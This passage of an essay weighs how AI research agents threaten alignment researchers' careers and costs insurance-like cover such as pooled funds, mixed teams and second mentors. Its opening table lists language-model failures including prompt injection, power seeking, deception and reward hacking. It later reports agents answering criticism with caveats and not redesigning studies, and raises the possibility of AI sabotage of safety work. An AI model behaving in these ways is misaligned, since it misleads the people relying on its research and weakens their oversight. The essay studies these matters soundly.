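| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user |
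| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it has internally represented as false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
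| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, had a separate AI monitor check its code, and trained a small model for about half an hour. The agents could read each other's results before trying again. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, where Chen and Kirchner work.

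Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the possible improvement it achieved on a test:

share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's score and 1 is perfect. A method that raises a score from 0.5 to 0.9 closes 80% of the gap. They combined three to five tests using the geometric mean, which gives zero if a method fails to improve any one of them. With two tests, closing 80% and 20% of the gap gives 40%, although the ordinary average is 50%. They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

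The best method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly persisted when another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation.

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

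Chen and colleagues say they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so is inflated by luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had very little to beat. Researchers at leading companies might also have done better.

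Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times with a human idea as their starting point and 30 times without one, and the two sets of runs did about equally well. This may worry specialists more than the first result. The AI model cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150 an hour, so an employer might see little reason to pay for their ideas.

But every run also began with a survey of published research, and the agents relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one established approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though this compares only single runs. Specialists in a well-studied problem may therefore be the easiest to replace, because they have already written down much of what an agent needs.

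### Where research agents fall short

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on a much less well-defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the AI model, plus computing for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed what the agents wrote.

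The agents did all the engineering without help, but reviewers rejected both of their papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. When automated reviewers criticised a weak design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They spent less than half of their budget for the AI model.

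These agents also ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the two studies' results probably differ more because of the task than the model. Chen and colleagues gave their agents a score to improve, while Kirgis and colleagues let theirs decide what would count as an answer. A second model, tested on one of the papers, made nearly all the same mistakes. However, the sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were judging. Newer models may not have these weaknesses, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some on more papers.

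*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and three colleagues, gives a reason to keep human experts even if agents' papers become convincing. Much alignment research involves vague tasks whose results are hard to check. The work may contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. A company could then wrongly believe it had made a system safe.

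### Would a generalist be safer?

As the MATS interviews suggested, a generalist who can run experiments on several agendas has little protection against automation. The same set of agents worked on all ten of Chen and colleagues' problems, switching training methods when another gave better results. A researcher who moved from jailbreaks to prompt injection would still be competing with those agents. An insurer covering specialists in all ten problems would therefore carry something closer to one risk than ten separate ones.

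Choosing questions, designing tests, and recognising when a result is wrong currently look safer. Chen and colleagues expect people to choose or build the tests and refine the methods that agents find. Some of this work favours specialists. The reviewers in Kirgis and colleagues' study could judge the agents' papers in detail because they had spent months on the same questions. Neither study tested purely mathematical work such as agent foundations, so they provide little evidence on whether specialists in that work are safer.

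Good judgement doesn't guarantee a job, though. One experienced researcher may be able to check the work of many agents, and employers who don't notice errors may see no reason to pay someone to find them. Newcomers also usually develop judgement by doing experimental work that agents can now do. Kallini's approach of learning the fundamentals well seems sensible, combined with knowing one problem deeply enough to tell when an agent has got it wrong.

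If agents really can reduce deception or power seeking cheaply, automation would help these researchers' impact stake even as it harmed their livelihood stake.

### Finding cover outside the field

A company that insures houses on a hurricane coast usually buys insurance of its own, called reinsurance, because one storm can lead most of its customers to claim at once. A pool of alignment researchers would need something similar. If its members pay in enough each year to support five people, it can't support sixty, and the members who still have jobs may be unable to pay more.

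One option is to build a reserve in advance. The Future Fund's promises to grantees turned out to be worth nothing, so the reserve would have to hold actual money. It should also avoid investments that could lose value when researchers lose their jobs. Technology shares, for example, would have been a poor choice in 2022. Money from several unconnected donors would reduce the chance of one bankruptcy wiping out the reserve or exposing all of it to clawbacks.

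The other option is to find backers whose income doesn't depend on the same donors or agendas. Universities can keep paying tenured staff when a research problem disappears, partly because those staff also teach. Governments can pay unemployment benefits from general taxation, although these rarely match a researcher's salary and many independent grantees don't qualify.

AI companies are another possible source of funding, since they would save money if agents took over research they now pay people to do. But researchers who relied on their money might hesitate to criticise them, just as some departing OpenAI staff hesitated to criticise the company when their shares were at stake. Companies could reduce that problem by paying into an independent fund before any jobs disappear and giving up any say in who receives the money.

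## A worked costing of retraining grants, mixed teams and mentorship

The size of such a fund would depend on how many specialists it covered, how often their agendas failed and whether the failures happened at the same time. Retraining grants are only one way to spread the loss. An employer can also run several agendas and move people between them, and a researcher can keep a second mentor who works on a different agenda.

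| | Retraining grant | Team with several agendas | Second mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Replaces it for a fixed time | Continues it while the employer has money | No cover |
| Skills | Pays for time to learn | New colleagues teach on the job | Advice on what to learn |
| Credit | No cover | Managers already know the person's work | A reference from another agenda |
| Contacts | No cover | The person keeps most colleagues | The person keeps some outside the old agenda |
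| What triggers help | Loss of a post or grant soon after a major backer withdraws | A manager closes a project | Nothing, because contact is regular |
| Who pays | Donors, employers or members | The employer and its funders | Mentors, in time |
| Moral hazard | High, because the fund sees little of the work | Lower, because managers see more | Very low |
| Adverse selection | Severe if people choose when to join | Some, when people apply for jobs | Slight |
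| Common shock | Claims can exhaust the fund | No cover if the other agendas or the employer's income fail too | The mentor may lose their own post |

### What a pool of 200 specialists would cost

These figures are illustrative, because there seem to be no published failure rates for alignment agendas. Suppose a fund covers 200 specialists, each with a 10% chance per year of losing their income because their specialism fails. The fund pays $50,000 for each claim, which is six months' pay for someone on $100,000 a year. On average 20 people claim each year, so the fund spends $1 million a year, or $5,000 per member.

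Some years will bring more claims than average. If the members' risks are independent, the standard deviation of the yearly number of claims is √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2, and enough money to pay 30 claims would cover 99 years in 100.

| Yearly failure rate | Average cost | Cost per member | Enough for 99 years in 100, with separate risks | Cost if a shock strikes half the members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
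| 5% | $0.5 million | $2,500 | $0.9 million (18 claims) | $5 million |
| 10% | $1 million | $5,000 | $1.5 million (30 claims) | $5 million |
| 20% | $2 million | $10,000 | $2.7 million (54 claims) | $5 million |

The fourth column is optimistic because specialists share agendas. If the 200 members worked on 20 agendas, with ten people on each, and everyone on a failed agenda claimed, the fund would need about $3 million to cover all claims in 99 years out of 100 at the 10% rate. That is twice the figure in the table, even if the agendas fail independently of one another.

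Common shocks affect the reserve a fund needs much more than the price it should charge. Suppose all the risk came from shocks that struck half the members once every five years on average. Each member would still face a 10% yearly risk, and the average yearly cost would still be $1 million. But most years would cost nothing and a year with a shock would cost $5 million, so a fund that charged just enough to cover the average could run out of money in its first year unless it started with a large reserve.

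### Funds that already exist

Sweden has run a pool of this kind for private-sector office workers since 1974. According to the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *Transition support*, employers pay 0.55% of their wage bill towards career advice, retraining and severance for staff made redundant. People aged 40 or over can have their unemployment benefit topped up to 70% of their old salary for up to 130 days.

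The alignment fund's $5,000 would be 5% of a $100,000 salary, about nine times the Swedish rate. Swedish employers probably pay less because redundancy is rarer than the 10% failure rate assumed here, and because the top-up only supplements state benefits. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise reports that 90% of completed cases in 2022 ended in a job, a business or long-term study. The Confederation helped set up the scheme, though, and its figure includes temporary jobs.

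Swedish workers get this cover through their employer's collective agreement, so they can't wait to join until they expect to lose their job. That restriction may be essential. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used people's own estimates of their chance of losing a job and concluded that adverse selection would make private unemployment insurance unprofitable at any price. A voluntary fund for alignment specialists would probably have the same problem, so enrolment should be automatic.

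Bridge funding, which pays researchers while they look for their next grant, is more common in universities and hospitals. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston offered $50,000 grants to researchers whose applications had missed the cutoff for NIH funding. *Results of a portfolio approach to intramural research funding* (Swaminathan, David and colleagues, 2020) reports 93 awards from 142 applications between 2010 and 2017, at a total cost of $4.5 million. About a third of applications failed, so researchers couldn't count on the money when choosing a topic. The hospital also couldn't calculate what it gained from its internal grants, partly because it had too little good data from recipients.

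American universities had to expand bridge funding quickly in 2025, when the federal government cancelled research grants in many fields at once. UAlbany (2025) announced $380,000 in bridge funding after losing 16 grants worth about $15 million, which replaced less than 3% of the money. Higher Ed Dive reports that Johns Hopkins University first offered up to $100,000 for delayed grants and $150,000 for cancelled ones, with half coming from matching funds. A year later it replaced this $12.5 million programme with one worth $60 million a year for two years. Departments can share the cost only if their own income survives the shock, and The Banner (2026) reports that Johns Hopkins stopped requiring them to contribute because most were short of money too.

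Another problem is that the field is small, so the people judging claims on a fund for alignment researchers would know many of the claimants. Gooen (2021), in *EA/Rationalist Safety Nets*, warns that it is hard to distinguish supporting promising people from giving money to friends. He also worries that a safety net makes it harder to leave a community, since people may pretend to share its beliefs to keep its support. Fixed payment rules would reduce the first problem. The fund could address the second by paying people who wanted to retrain for work outside AI safety.

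### Moving people instead of dismissing them

Suppose an employer has 20 researchers, and each agenda it works on has a separate 10% chance of failing in a given year. If all 20 work on one agenda, there is a 10% chance that they all need new work and have no other team to join. If they are split evenly across four agendas, the chance that at least one agenda fails rises to 34%, but a single failure affects only five people, and the other three teams can take them in. Either way, the employer has to find new work for an average of two people a year.

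The five produce less while they learn. If a researcher on $100,000 does half as much useful work in their first year on a new agenda, the employer loses about $50,000 of work, the same as the fund's payment. Colleagues also spend time teaching them. Mixed teams may therefore be no cheaper than grants, but the researcher keeps a salary and colleagues who can vouch for them.

Several projects that all rely on the same method would give much less cover. Three teams might use probes to study deception, sycophancy and power seeking. If probes stopped working, all three would need to retrain at once, and none could teach the others a different method.

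The evidence from real laboratories is mainly about having several sources of money. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) uses tax records to compare staff in laboratories that won a renewal of a major NIH grant. It compares laboratories that had a funding gap of more than 30 days before the renewal money arrived with those without such a gap.

In laboratories with only one major grant, a funding gap raised the share of staff with no job in the United States by 3 percentage points, a relative increase of about 40%. About half of these additional people appear to have left the country. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their continuously funded peers. In laboratories with more than one of these grants, a gap had no detectable effect on jobs or pay. Postdoctoral researchers and graduate students were most affected.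 Professors kept their jobs, which Tham and colleagues attribute to long contracts and university support.

None of these laboratories had lost a research topic, because the NIH eventually renewed every grant in the study. The laboratories' other grants may also have funded similar work. The results are therefore good evidence that an employer with several grants can keep its staff through a gap in funding, but not that it could find them useful work after an agenda failed.

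### The price of a second mentor

Mentorship could cover the losses that money replaces least well. *The case for EA endeavour career insurance* suggests that people promise in advance to act as a reference or contact for someone they trust, in case that person's risky project fails. A second mentor, working on a different agenda, could make the same promise to a researcher. Regular meetings would help the mentor write a credible reference, since one from someone who barely knows the researcher would carry little weight.

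Mentoring each of the 200 specialists for an hour a month would take 2,400 hours a year, or roughly one and a half full-time jobs. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid experienced researchers, that would cost $360,000, or $1,800 a specialist. An hour a week would take about 10,000 hours and cost $1.5 million, more than the expected cost of the grants.

It would be cheaper to meet monthly and offer more help only after someone loses their specialism. Giving a weekly hour for six months to the 20 people who do so in an average year would add 520 hours, or $78,000. But senior researchers are scarce, so funding may not be enough to secure these hours. After a common shock, 100 people might need weekly help while some of their mentors were looking for work themselves.

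### Leaving part of the loss with the researcher

Partial cover means the researcher bears some of the loss. This makes a fund cheaper and gives researchers a reason to avoid claiming or to find work sooner. The community in the hidden-effort model also insured its members only partially.

*Risk management in the use of published statistical results for policy decisions* (Ermini Leaf, 2024) describes two common ways to divide a loss when researchers guarantee the results of policies they recommend. The guarantor can pay only the part of a loss above some amount, or a fixed proportion of every loss. A fund that insures careers could likewise pay everything above the first $10,000 of a loss, or 80% of the total. On a $50,000 loss, either rule pays $40,000, which lowers the expected cost per member from $5,000 to $4,000. On a $100,000 loss, the first rule pays $90,000 and the second pays $80,000.

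The first rule protects people better from a very large loss, but once they have lost $10,000, further weeks without work cost them nothing until the cover ends. Under the second, they pay a fifth of every further loss, so they still have a reason to look for work.

A waiting period before payments begin would also leave part of the loss with the researcher. This could be a mistake, because Tham and colleagues found that gaps of one to three months did about as much harm as longer ones. One of the laboratory heads they interviewed had lost a technician who found another job before the money arrived. A fund could instead pay immediately and reduce the payments later.

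The University of Michigan combined partial cover with reassignment when it lost federal grants. *Details on new research funding program* (2025) describes a university program that covers up to half of eligible costs for up to six months, with the researcher's school or college paying the rest. The program can cover salaries only for people the university can't move to other work. The grant must also have been formally cancelled, so researchers get nothing if their grant ends without renewal, which is how many alignment specialists would lose their income.

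*An Emergency Fund for Effective Altruists* proposed a different limit for donors in financial trouble. The fund would pay a person at most half of their lifetime donations, up to $75,000, so that nobody could profit by joining and making a false claim. One commenter objected that this gives the most cover to the richest people, although poorer people are more likely to need it. A limit based on past salary would have the same fault to a lesser degree, so a flat payment may be fairer to researchers who have accepted low pay.

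Researchers could also share losses without a fund, if they trusted each other to pay. If two specialists on separate agendas each agreed to pay half of the other's loss, each one's chance of bearing the equivalent of a whole loss would fall from 10% to 1% a year, but each would also have an 18% chance of bearing half a loss.

### Objections to cushioning a failure

Researchers may give up too early if they have something to fall back on. *The case for EA endeavour career insurance* accepts that some people work well under pressure, but argues that desperation for results is probably bad for a group's culture. Better evidence comes from Canada, which extended job-protected maternity leave to a year for women who gave birth on or after 31 December 2000. In *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016) compared mothers who gave birth before and after the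 extension took effect, using fathers to account for other changes.

Longer leave raised the share of mothers who were self-employed five years later by 1.9 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among women from industries where people who leave to start a business and then return take a large pay cut. The option of returning therefore encouraged some women to take the risk of self-employment, and many were still self-employed long after the option had expired. Starting a business differs from spending years on a research method, but the result makes it less likely that a fallback stops people from persisting. An employer could offer something similar by keeping a researcher's post open for a year while they try a neglected agenda.

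Support could instead keep people in failing agendas, depending largely on what the money pays for. SNS's *Structural transformation of the Swedish labor market* (2023) recommends helping workers in shrinking industries find new jobs, and warns that subsidies for reduced working hours may slow change unnecessarily. An employer that promised to keep an agenda open could cause the same problem in alignment. The employer would do better to promise the researcher a salary and remain free to close the project.

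Funders can also push people out of unpopular work too forcefully. The University at Buffalo's *Bridge Funding Programs* include grants of up to $25,000 for moving into areas that federal agencies now favour. Recipients must apply for outside funding within a year. Similar terms in alignment would send displaced specialists to the agendas that already had the most backers, making the field less diverse.

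A third objection is that broad training is cheaper than insurance, but this would be true only if training took less than 5% of a specialist's time, or about two and a half weeks a year. At a 20% failure rate, the limit would be about five weeks. If each specialist on $100,000 spent a tenth of their time learning a second agenda, it would cost $10,000 a year, twice the expected cost of the grant. Specialists who train in advance also have to guess which agendas will last, with less information than those who retrain after a failure.

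But not all of that time is lost if the training produces useful research. The Italian professors who published outside their main field had little or no citation penalty. A specialist could spend a fortnight a year on a project with their second mentor, which would use about $4,000 worth of their time even if it produced nothing. They would still need a grant if they lost their income, but they would already have worked with someone who could recommend them for a new post.
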